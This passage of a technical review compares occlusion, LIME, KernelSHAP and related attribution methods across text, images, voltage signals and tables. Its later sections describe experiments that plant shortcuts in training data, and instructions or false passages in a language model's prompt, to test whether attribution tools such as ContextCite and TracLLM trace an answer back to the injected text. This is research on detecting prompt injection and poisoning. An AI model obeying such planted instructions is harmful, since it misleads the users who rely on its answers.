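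The last two rows are based on only 15 notes for the either-of-two rule and 12 for the any-of-three rule, with each note explained on several models. The gaps between KernelSHAP and the other two methods are still statistically significant.

Repeating occlusion's calls to match KernelSHAP's budget would not have closed the gap, because these models return the same output every time. It would be more useful to remove words in pairs. For one 15-word note, occlusion needs 16 calls, and removing every pair takes another 105. Those 121 calls are enough to expose two interchangeable words. Exposing three also requires removing every set of three, which brings the total to 576 calls, more than the 512 coalitions that KernelSHAP used.

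## Removal experiments on images, signals and tables

Photographs and voltage recordings have no natural units like the words in a text, so an evaluator has to choose units for the explanation and blocks to remove in the test. Both choices affect the result. Two studies of the same kinds of image model used different settings and ranked occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP in different orders.

### Deletion and insertion curves

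To draw a deletion curve, the program removes blocks of the input one after another, starting with the highest-scored, and records the model's output after each removal. For an insertion curve, it starts from an input in which the replacement rule has filled every position and restores the blocks in the same order. With $m$ equal blocks and outputs $p_0, \dots, p_m$, the area under either curve is

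$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

As in the text experiments, a small deletion area and a large insertion area are good.

In the four-word text used earlier, the output rises by 0.6 if at least one of A, B and C is present, and by 0.2 if D is present. Removing the words in the order A, D, B, C gives outputs of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, a deletion area of 0.60. Restoring them in the same order gives an insertion area of 0.65. Occlusion ranks D first, and both of its areas are 0.55, which is better on deletion and worse on insertion.

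If the insertion and deletion curves use the same replacement rule, inserting blocks in one order produces the same altered inputs as deleting them in the reverse order. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so the areas under its two curves are equal on average. The insertion area minus the deletion area therefore measures how much better than chance a ranking is.

Either area alone also depends on the input. If a model stays confident about a damaged input, both areas will be large for any ranking, so comparisons between methods should use the same inputs.

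### Choosing the units

Larger units require fewer model calls, but occlusion can still need many for microscope slides of tissue because the slides are so big. A slide of one billion pixels contains about 20,000 squares of 224 by 224 pixels, and occlusion needs one call for each square.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani et al. (2026) note that methods based on random masks can need thousands of model calls per slide. They also warn that a blank square doesn't look like tissue, which distorts the scores. Larger units make each blank area bigger.

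The units a method uses also affect its result in a removal test. All pixels in a super-pixel share one score, so a test that removes smaller blocks must break ties arbitrarily. A test that removes larger blocks must average the scores within each block, which can hide a small but important region. A method whose units match the test's blocks avoids both problems.

### Disturbances in voltage signals

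Power companies monitor voltage for disturbances such as sags, spikes and interruptions. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) explained the predictions of a neural network that recognises 15 types of disturbance. The network takes ten cycles of the voltage (640 measurements) as input and correctly classifies 99.4 per cent of artificial test signals.

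Occlusion replaced one cycle of 64 measurements with zeros and moved this window along in steps of eight, which gave 73 positions and took 74 model calls. Each measurement's score was the average over the windows that covered it. LIME and KernelSHAP each scored 40 groups of 16 measurements, using 128 altered copies with some groups set to zero.

The comparison used 150 signals, ten of each type. LIME gave zero scores throughout 86 of them, and Chen and colleagues report its results only for the other 64. The table includes occlusion's results on the same 64 signals where available. Occlusion's deletion and monotonicity figures for these signals are calculated from the reported differences between the methods.

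| Measure | Occlusion, 150 signals | KernelSHAP, 150 signals | Occlusion, 64 signals | LIME, 64 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores inside the disturbance | 0.639 | 0.625 | 0.770 | 0.816 |
| Overlap with the disturbance | 0.666 | 0.601 | not given | 0.741 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.423 | 0.475 | 0.469 |
| Insertion area | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| Monotonicity | 0.224 | 0.014 | 0.274 | 0.092 |

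KernelSHAP was worse than occlusion on deletion, by 0.114 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.083 to 0.146), and the two were equal on insertion. KernelSHAP's insertion area was 0.064 larger than its deletion area, so its ranking was better than chance, but the same difference for occlusion was 0.178.

Most of LIME's advantage over occlusion in insertion area (0.769 against 0.487) comes from the choice of signals. On the 64 signals used to score LIME, occlusion reached 0.726. The remaining difference of 0.043 was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the deletion areas were nearly equal. On the 86 signals that LIME left blank, occlusion's insertion area was still about 0.12 larger than its deletion area, so those signals did contain parts that affected the model's output.

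LIME's settings probably caused many of the blank maps. Chen and colleagues fitted its linear formula with a lasso penalty of 0.01. In the usual form of the lasso, with coin-flip masks weighted equally, that penalty sets a group's score to zero if its average effect on the probability is below about 0.04. If 40 groups shared a probability of 1 equally, each would have an effect of only 0.025. A smaller penalty might have produced usable scores from the same 128 copies.

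#### Localisation and monotonicity

The table's first two measures compare the scores with the part of the signal that contains the disturbance, which is known exactly because the signals are artificial. The first is the share of the total score that falls inside the disturbance. The second is the Jaccard index, or degree of overlap, between the disturbance and an equal number of the highest-scored measurements. Both test localisation, so a faithful explanation can do badly on them if the network relies on another part of the signal.

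Eight of the 15 types have a component that lasts the whole recording, so almost any explanation scores close to 1 on them. The overall averages therefore hide much of how explanations score on shorter disturbances. On the full test set of 3,000 signals, occlusion placed 44 per cent of its scores inside voltage swells, 3 per cent inside spikes and 1 per cent inside impulsive transients.

Occlusion's wide window always gives low values to very short disturbances. Suppose the network relies only on a spike that lasts one measurement. Eight windows contain the spike, and together they cover 120 measurements. After averaging, the spike's measurement receives only 1/64 of the total score. With groups of 16, KernelSHAP could give it 1/16.

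Replacing part of the signal with zeros causes a different problem with interruptions, because the voltage is already close to zero and the replacement changes little. Chen and colleagues suggest this may explain why only 12.5 per cent of occlusion's scores fell inside interruptions. LIME and KernelSHAP used the same replacement, so they should have the same problem.

Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a window's average score and the drop in probability when that window alone is removed. Chen and colleagues warn that this favours occlusion, which measures exactly those drops, so occlusion's correlation of only 0.224 is surprising. It is probably low partly because they converted all scores to absolute values, so a window whose removal makes the network more confident can rank as high as one whose removal makes it less confident. KernelSHAP's near-zero result is weak evidence against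 it, because Shapley values also average over cases where other parts of the input are removed.

#### Budget and running time

The median time per signal, over five signals on eight processor cores, was 0.125 seconds for occlusion, 0.226 for LIME and 0.239 for KernelSHAP. These times were roughly proportional to the number of model calls.

Chen and colleagues did not try larger budgets for LIME or KernelSHAP, so it is unknown whether more calls would close the gap. KernelSHAP had only 3.2 copies per group, and the SHAP library's automatic setting would have used 2,128 copies in total. More copies would reduce the random error in its scores, but the deletion test removes blocks of 64 measurements, the same width as occlusion's window. This gives occlusion an advantage that a larger budget would not remove.

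A better test would use these ten blocks as the units for KernelSHAP too. They form only 1,024 coalitions, so at the recorded speed, exact Shapley values would take about two seconds per signal. That is 15 times as long as occlusion takes, but still practical for examining a recorded fault.

Chen and colleagues varied the budget only for their own method, which repeats occlusion on slightly different versions of the network to show how much the scores depend on its exact weights. They tried 5, 20, 50 and 100 versions. One summary of the results uses each measurement's fifth-percentile score across versions. By that summary, the share inside the disturbance rose from 0.633 with 5 versions to 0.648 with 100, on the 142 signals with usable scores at every budget.

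Changing all the weights took 27.7 seconds per signal with 100 versions, while changing only the final layer took about 0.11 seconds because the program could reuse the results from the earlier layers. Neither approach was significantly more faithful than ordinary occlusion on deletion, insertion or monotonicity, so the extra computation is useful only for estimating how uncertain the scores are.

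### Image benchmarks

The largest comparison on images is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It compares 17 explanation methods on photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures, using three kinds of neural network. It also covers three-dimensional medical scans, called volumes, and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points. Eleven of its measures test faithfulness, and the table shows each method's average rank on them, where 1 is best.

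| Data | Methods ranked | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Volumes | 17 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

On images, occlusion was about average, while LIME and KernelSHAP were near the bottom. Occlusion ranked ahead of both on nine of the eleven measures. For insertion, occlusion came 12th, KernelSHAP 16th and LIME 17th, and for deletion they came 15th, 16th and 17th in the same order. For sufficiency, both ranked ahead of occlusion, with KernelSHAP 8th, LIME 9th and occlusion 10th.

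Occlusion's rank depends greatly on the measure. It came second on a measure that removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the pixels' scores, but 16th on pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of their scores. KernelSHAP's results were much more consistent across measures, and rarely good. An evaluator who used only one or two measures could therefore have ranked occlusion among the best methods or among the worst.

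Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional data such as images. They found that both methods depend strongly on how well the grid or super-pixels suit the image, and that adjusting these for each image takes a lot of time. The low ranks are therefore partly due to the grid or super-pixels used. LIME had the best average rank of all 14 methods on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions.

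The result for volumes is doubtful. Three of the eleven measures produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, and most of that ranking follows the order in which the results table lists the methods. This suggests that the scores were tied and the ranks mean little. Without these three measures, occlusion's average rank is 8.3, compared with 11.0 for LIME and 10.6 for KernelSHAP, so occlusion moves from last to first among these three methods.

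Guo and colleagues followed LATEC in using photographs and retina scans with the same three kinds of network, but got different results. They averaged the ranks of 15 methods, including their own, over ten faithfulness measures.

| Data and model | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, DeiT | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Photographs, ResNet50 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
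| Retina scans, DeiT | 8.5 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| Retina scans, EfficientNet | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| Retina scans, ResNet50 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 12.1 |

KernelSHAP beat occlusion on photographs with all three networks, although it used only ten altered copies of each picture. On retina scans, it did much better than occlusion with one network and worse with the other two. Klein and colleagues had found that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another.

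Deletion and insertion can also rank the same explanations differently. On retina scans with DeiT, KernelSHAP had the best deletion area, 0.314 compared with 0.466 for LIME and 0.479 for occlusion. Occlusion had the best insertion area, 0.903 compared with 0.888 for KernelSHAP and 0.689 for LIME.

The detailed results also contain an error, because the figures for photographs with DeiT are identical to those for retina scans with EfficientNet, although the summary gives the two tasks different ranks. These results are weaker evidence than LATEC's because of that error and because each explanation used only ten copies. They still show that the order of the three methods on images depends on the settings.

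### Tables with few columns

Computing exact Shapley values is practical for a table with few columns. Eight columns form 256 coalitions and 11 columns form 2,048. With one replacement row, exact values for 12 columns require 4,096 model calls, fewer than LIME makes by default. With 100 replacement rows, 11 columns require 204,800 calls, which take about two seconds if the model needs ten microseconds per row.

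Computation is therefore no reason to leave Shapley values out of a test on such a table, or to estimate them from a small sample. Guo and colleagues nevertheless used only ten samples on these tables too. On a table of wholesale customers with seven columns, where running all 128 coalitions would have given exact values, KernelSHAP had an average rank of 8.9 out of 9, compared with 5.9 for occlusion and 2.7 for LIME. On a health survey with eight columns, the average ranks were 3.3 for occlusion, 3.9 for KernelSHAP and 4.7 for LIME.

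Their results also suggest that a difference of 1.4 in average rank may not be meaningful. They list "occlusion" and "feature ablation" as separate methods, but with a window one column wide, both remove one column at a time and should give the same scores. The two methods' average ranks on the customer table were still 5.9 and 4.5.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 columns. Feature ablation here is occlusion that replaces a value with its column's average. They used logistic regression and two kinds of tree model, and gave LIME and KernelSHAP 200 samples each.

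One of their tests correlates the scores with the changes in output when columns are altered. They grouped the models by predictive performance, and the average correlations for the groups ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for occlusion, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues point out that occlusion and this test change the input in similar ways, so the test's design largely determines the result.

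LIME has a further disadvantage in this test. Pereira and colleagues made LIME's altered copies by adding random noise to each column, so its coefficients estimate slopes. The effect of replacing a column with its average also depends on how far the row's value is from that average. LIME could therefore recover the slopes of a linear model perfectly and still fail to match these effects.

Occlusion has no similar advantage in the study's other faithfulness test, selectivity, which removes columns in order of importance. For predictions that all the models got right, the methods were practically equal, with averages over the groups of 0.505 for occlusion, 0.511 for LIME and 0.519 for KernelSHAP (lower is better). For a table with 93 columns, the average in this study, occlusion takes 94 model calls, while LIME and KernelSHAP use 200 each.

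When Pereira and colleagues changed the inputs slightly, KernelSHAP's scores were the least stable. Sampling error probably contributed, since 200 samples is only about two per column for an average table. For the table with 1,776 columns, 200 samples cannot determine the scores without further assumptions.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared SHAP and LIME without an occlusion baseline. They used two tables, one of California house prices with 8 columns and one of wine quality with 11. For each table, they trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality. They shifted each column by the same amount and compared the change in output with the size of the column's score.

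| Test | House prices: SHAP | House prices: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and change in output | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Shifting the top column does not change the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two scores does not match the ratio of the changes | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME was equal or better on every row, but the shifts test sensitivity to a small change, which Shapley values don't measure. In a linear model, a column at its average value has a Shapley value of zero however steep its slope, provided the replacement values have the same average. An exact Shapley value can therefore fail this test. Occlusion that replaces a column with its average can fail too. Running it would have taken only 9 or 12 calls per row.

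Spieker and colleagues also checked whether differences between the models' explanations matched differences in their behaviour. On the wine data, SHAP gave two models different top columns in 12 per cent of comparisons, and in 66 per cent of those cases the models' sensitivities did not match the difference. LIME gave all 27 models the same top column in almost every case. This could mean that one column dominates or that LIME misses real differences between the models, but Spieker and colleagues do not settle which.

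## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests can favour methods that alter the input in the same way as the test. Researchers can avoid this bias by designing tasks where they know what the model relies on, then checking whether the scores point to it. Delaunay's medical notes with code words are one example. Other researchers plant evidence in the training data, invent a task from scratch, or hide instructions in a long document.

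### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A classifier that learns to trust "3 out of 10" in a film review may ignore the rest of the text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted simpler shortcuts of this kind, using tokens that never occur in the original data. Under the first rule, a single token determined the label. Under the second, that token determined the label only if another token was also present. Under the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The researchers inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies by the rule, and added them to the training data, which grew by 20 per cent. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens alone into ordinary texts, so that the model had to learn the whole rule.

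A model might ignore a planted shortcut, so two checks tested whether the models relied on it. First, each model had to be almost perfect on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7 per cent. Second, models trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts, to show that the other words did not reveal the label. These models all scored 50 per cent.

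In about half of these texts, the original words support the same label as the shortcut, so removing the shortcut might change little. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

They ran LIME and three gradient methods on BERT and on an LSTM, but not occlusion or KernelSHAP. The table shows precision, the share of the top-scored tokens that belong to the shortcut. For one-token shortcuts this covers only the top token, and for the others it covers the top two. Each figure is an average over three datasets: film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

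| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
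| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the size of the gradient beat LIME on both two-token rules, even though it takes one backward pass and LIME used 3,000 model calls. On the LSTM, it did much worse than LIME. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past its layers, make its gradients less noisy. LIME was more consistent across the two models, with an average precision of 0.83 on BERT and 0.85 on the LSTM at 3,000 calls. Most of its improvement came between 100 and 1,000 calls.

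The replacement rule mattered as much as the budget. On BERT, with film-review sentences and the token-in-context rule, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted words. Fine-tuning had used the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which may explain the difference in precision between the two tokens.

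With a two-token rule, a precision of 0.5 can mean that a method always finds one token and never the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measured how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every token in the rule. For the token-in-context rule in full film reviews, the average on BERT was 97 tokens with LIME and 2 with the size of the gradient. A developer who read only LIME's top ten tokens would often see only half the rule.

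Methods that succeeded on an easy shortcut could also fail on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in full film reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut depended on two tokens. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a result for one model and one kind of shortcut cannot be assumed to hold for another. Each of their figures comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

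### Tasks built from scratch

In arithmetic tasks, the correct size of each score is known as well as its rank. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained very small LSTMs on sequences in which two numbers were marked. The network had to either add the marked numbers or subtract the second from the first, ignoring the rest. Occlusion replaced each position with zeros.

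If the network computes $n_a - n_b$, occlusion should be exact. Setting $n_a$ to zero changes the output to $-n_b$, so $n_a$ receives a score of $n_a$. Likewise, $n_b$ receives a score of $-n_b$.

On addition, occlusion's scores correlated almost perfectly with the marked numbers (0.9999). On subtraction, the correlation was 0.99 for the first number but −0.69 for the second, where −1 would be perfect. Only 25 per cent of the total score, ignoring signs, fell on the two marked positions. Spreading the score evenly over the 13 or 14 positions would have put about 15 per cent there. Gradient times input had correlations of 0.98 and −0.99, and put 98 per cent of its score on the marked positions.

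Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion disrupts the network's computation because it leaves only one marked number, while every training sequence had two. In that case, the scores correctly measure how the output changed, but the network was no longer subtracting when it produced the new output. Arras and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, which would have had the same problem because both would have used many sequences with one or no marked number.

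A model can also be built so that each input's contribution to its output is known. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used a search-ranking model that passes each of 100 columns through its own small network and adds the resulting scores. They compared explanations with these scores for the documents that the model ranked second and tenth in 20 searches. In most cases, their own LIME variants matched the scores more closely than standard LIME or KernelSHAP did. No method was best throughout, and the order of the methods depended on the number of samples and the document's rank.

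However, the sub-scores are a doubtful standard for KernelSHAP. In an additive model, a column's exact Shapley value is its sub-score minus the average sub-score over the replacement values. A column that adds 5 points to every document has a sub-score of 5 and a Shapley value of 0, so estimating Shapley values accurately can lower KernelSHAP's score. With the same replacement values, occlusion gives the exact Shapley values for an additive model, and with a single replacement row it needs only 101 calls. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues did not include occlusion.

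### ContextCite

Evidence can also be planted in a language model's prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. ContextCite, the relative of LIME that appeared in earlier comparisons, traces a statement in the model's answer to sentences in the documents it was given. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe the procedure:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the context by a coin flip.
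2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability $p$ of the original statement.
3. Convert $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a linear formula can.
4. After 32 to 256 such runs, fit a linear formula with the lasso and use its coefficients as scores.

ContextCite weights all copies equally, unlike LIME. In one example, it used 32 calls for a context of 98 sentences, relying on the lasso's assumption that few of them matter. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each sentence on its own and counted how many deletions changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. Usually only a few did, but this count misses sentences that repeat one another.

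With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion on three datasets and two models. Contexts averaged 32 sentences in the news dataset and 166 in a Wikipedia dataset, so occlusion needed about the same number of calls on the first and about five times as many on the second. One of the two measures correlated the predicted and actual effects of random deletions, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to the same kind of deletions. The other measured the effect of deleting the one, three or five highest-scored sentences. When only one sentence is deleted, no method can beat occlusion, by definition.

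Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context, such as a demand that the answer mention a particular phrase. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first more than 95 per cent of the time. The test sets were small. One had 20 handwritten attacks, and another had the 22 attacks that succeeded out of 1,000 attempts at automatic optimisation.

ContextCite was arguably right in one of the cases counted as a miss. The model had refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so that sentence probably caused the refusal and the label was probably wrong. The second check by Bastings and colleagues is meant to catch this kind of error.

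### When several planted texts work together

Whether deleting texts jointly helps depends on how the planted texts combine. Suppose a model gives the planted answer with probability 1 when it has enough of the planted evidence, and with probability 0 otherwise. Each planted text then has these exact scores:

| Planted texts | Occlusion | Linear fit, equal weights | Shapley value | Text on its own |
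|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, both needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five, any one enough | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last column shows single-text scoring, which runs the model on one text at a time and records the probability of the original answer. This method fails when two texts are both needed, and occlusion fails when any one of several texts is enough. The Shapley value and the linear fit give planted texts a positive score in every row, although the linear fit's score is small when there are five interchangeable texts.

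Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested these methods on inputs containing five interchangeable texts. In one experiment, they planted the same instruction, which told the model to give a particular wrong answer, at five random places in documents of more than 10,000 words, then divided each document into 100-word passages. In another, they planted five texts with false information among 50 retrieved for a question. Each method had to select the five passages most responsible for the answer. The table gives averages over three datasets for each experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model.

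| Method | Instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False information: precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text scoring | 0.96 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0.19 | 0.15 | 279 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 26 |
| Shapley sampling, small budget | 0.73 | 0.60 | 639 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 135 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 copies | 0.80 | 0.66 | 474 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 151 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.79 | 469 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 125 |
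| Shapley sampling, large budget | 0.95 | 0.79 | 2,620 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 264 |

Recall is the share of planted passages that a method found. It could not reach 1 for the instructions because some instructions ran across two passages and both counted, which made about six planted passages per document.

Occlusion did very badly, as the exact scores predict, and was not especially fast. A document from one dataset has about 112 passages, so occlusion needs about 113 calls, less than a quarter of ContextCite's 500. It still took almost half as long as ContextCite, because each occlusion call contains nearly the whole document, while ContextCite's random deletions leave about half. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to running time when inputs are very long.

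Single-text scoring matched TracLLM on the planted instructions in about a hundredth of the time. This test suits single-text scoring best because each planted instruction works alone. When only one text was planted, single-text scoring found 84 per cent of the instruction passages and 78 per cent of the false texts, compared with 93 and 92 per cent for TracLLM. Wang and colleagues also split an instruction across two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other containing an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. Single-text scoring found 14 per cent of these texts, and TracLLM found 95 per cent.

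The results for occlusion come only from the arrangement that suits it worst. The exact scores imply that occlusion should find a single planted instruction, and both halves of a split one, as reliably as the joint methods do. Delaunay's results with code words are consistent with this. The extra calls for joint deletion are therefore most useful when the input is likely to contain repetition, as retrieved documents often do.

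### What a larger budget changes

Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values by adding the passages one at a time in random orders. The small budget was five orders for the instructions and ten for the false information, and the large budget was 20 for both.

A short calculation shows why five orders were too few. In each order, only the first of the five planted instructions changes the answer, and it takes all the credit. An instruction that never comes first scores zero. After $m$ orders, the expected share of instructions with any credit is

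$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^m$$

This is 67 per cent for five orders and 99 per cent for 20. Measured precision rose from 0.73 to 0.95, so the poor result at the small budget was mostly sampling error. The improvement on false information was smaller, partly because ten orders already cover 89 per cent.

ContextCite has a different problem. Each of the five instructions affects the answer only if the other four are missing, which happens in a sixteenth of its copies, or about 31 out of 500, so each instruction's score is small. More copies make the score less noisy, but it still converges to a small value. Wang and colleagues also varied the budgets on ten shortened documents. TracLLM beat both Shapley sampling and ContextCite at small budgets. Shapley sampling caught up at large budgets, but ContextCite did not.

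TracLLM does well at a small budget because it never scores all the passages at once. To find five passages, it first divides the document into eight groups and scores each group as a unit. It keeps the best five groups, halves them, scores the resulting ten, and continues until each group is a single passage. For 112 passages, 20 orders per round take about 960 calls, compared with 560 for five orders of all the passages. The total time is similar because TracLLM removes the discarded groups from the prompt, which makes later calls shorter. At 40,000 words, Shapley sampling with 20 orders took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

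Wang and colleagues also average only the highest 20 per cent of a group's contributions across the orders, which stops interchangeable texts from diluting one another's scores. In one test with five false texts, this raised precision by up to 0.12. They repeat the search with single-text scoring and with occlusion, and give each passage its highest score from the three searches. The final scores are good for finding passages, but they are no longer Shapley values.

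### From planted to natural evidence

The main finding of Bastings and colleagues is that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues point out that this limits the usefulness of the Bastings test, because a result for a model trained on planted shortcuts may not hold for the model and data that someone wants to explain. Planting text in a prompt lets the test run on the model in use, but the task is still artificial.

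Planted evidence is also unusually concentrated. A token that determines the label, or a sentence that determines the answer, has a large effect and clear boundaries. In an ordinary review, dozens of words may each shift the probability slightly, and there is no agreed list of which words matter. Most of these tests check only whether the planted text ranks near the top, so a method can pass while giving all the other words meaningless scores.

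A planted text may not be the cause of a particular answer. In a version of the false-information test with three planted texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 68 per cent of the questions in one dataset, but also to 17 per cent when nothing was planted. Up to a quarter of the 68 per cent might therefore have appeared anyway. By contrast, the model never gave the attacker's answer without the planted instructions, and it did so in at most 3 per cent of cases after TracLLM's top five passages were removed.

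Wang and colleagues had to use a weaker standard for natural documents. They asked another language model whether the passage that TracLLM ranked first supported the answer, and it did in 77 per cent of cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a sentence can support a true statement without having caused it, because the model may have already known the fact. A sentence can also cause a false statement that it does not support, if the model misreads it.

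They also traced a well-known mistake in which Google's AI search summary recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. TracLLM searched 303 comments in an online discussion and found the joke that had suggested the glue. However, they ran the search with Llama 3.1 8B, while a Google model had written the summary. The result identifies the comment that would lead Llama to give that advice. The same comment probably misled Google's model, but the experiment did not test that.

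## How far removal tests can be trusted

Most of the evidence on which method is more faithful comes from removal tests, but these tests have faults. Some repeat the calculation that a method used to produce its scores, so that method automatically ranks first. Most also run the model on inputs unlike its training data, where its output may mean little.

### When the test repeats the method

Which method does better in a removal test can depend on how many units the test removes, even when the scores stay the same. Occlusion gives its highest score to the unit whose removal lowers the output most, so no method can beat it in a test that removes only the highest-scored unit and records the drop. In the four-word text, where A, B and C are interchangeable, removing occlusion's top word, D, lowers the output by 0.2, while removing A, a top word under the partly sampled KernelSHAP scores, changes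 nothing. If the test removes three words, removing KernelSHAP's top three, A, B and C, lowers the output by 0.6, while removing occlusion's top three, D and two of the others, lowers it by only 0.2.

The overlap between a test and a method can be less obvious. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) examines six tests. One of them removes each word on its own and correlates the words' scores with the resulting outputs, reversing the sign so that 1 is the best result. Occlusion scores a word by subtracting this same output from the original one, so it gets a perfect 1 whenever the drops differ between words. On the four-word text, the partly sampled KernelSHAP scores get −1, the worst possible result, because they are lowest for D, the only word whose removal changes the output.

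Other tests favour Shapley values in the same way. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the scores add up to the total change in output. Any method that guarantees this sum passes automatically. On the four-word text, occlusion's scores fail, while the partly sampled KernelSHAP scores pass even though they rank D last.

A measure called infidelity shows how the choice of removals decides the winner. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use it as one of three examples of tests that disagree. When the test removes whole units, infidelity is

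$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - [v(N) - v(N \setminus R)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $R$ is the random set of removed units and $\phi_i$ is the score of unit $i$. It measures how badly the scores predict the drop in output, so lower is better. If $R$ always contains one word of the four-word text, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the exact Shapley values have 0.03. If $R$ is the whole text, occlusion has 0.36 and the Shapley values have 0. If the test draws $R$ with KernelSHAP's own weights, no scores with the correct total can beat the exact Shapley values, because KernelSHAP minimises the same error.

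Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation. In the United States, for example, a lender must give a rejected applicant a notice of the principal reasons for the decision. They examined one bank's proposed procedure, which selects a fixed number of reasons by average Shapley contribution. The purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's design choices but does not settle others.

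A method can also search directly for the explanation that scores best on a test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the beam search that Madsen and colleagues later used. Even with one beam, the search beat LIME by a clear margin and ran more than ten times faster. The paper argues that anyone who accepts these two measures as the standard has no reason to use another explainer. But a reader who dislikes that conclusion could equally take it as a reason to doubt the measures.

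*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) did something similar for images, training a network to produce scores with the largest possible insertion area. The method also did well on measures it was not trained on, including a check that explanations change when the model's weights are randomised, so it probably does more than exploit one test. The paper also shows that insertion and deletion are equivalent if both use the same replacement rule, but its formula for deletion removes the lowest-scored features first, so the usual deletion test still provides separate evidence.

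The same overlap affects comparisons with gradient methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* reports that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods when the test switched features on and off. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when the test made small continuous changes. Removal-based methods therefore do better than gradients in removal tests partly because these tests also switch features on and off.

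### Inputs unlike the training data

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining so that an evaluator can tell whether performance fell because information was removed or because the altered input was unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reject this reasoning for a single trained model. They argue that if the model's confidence drops when words are replaced, the replacement must have caused the drop, because nothing else changed.

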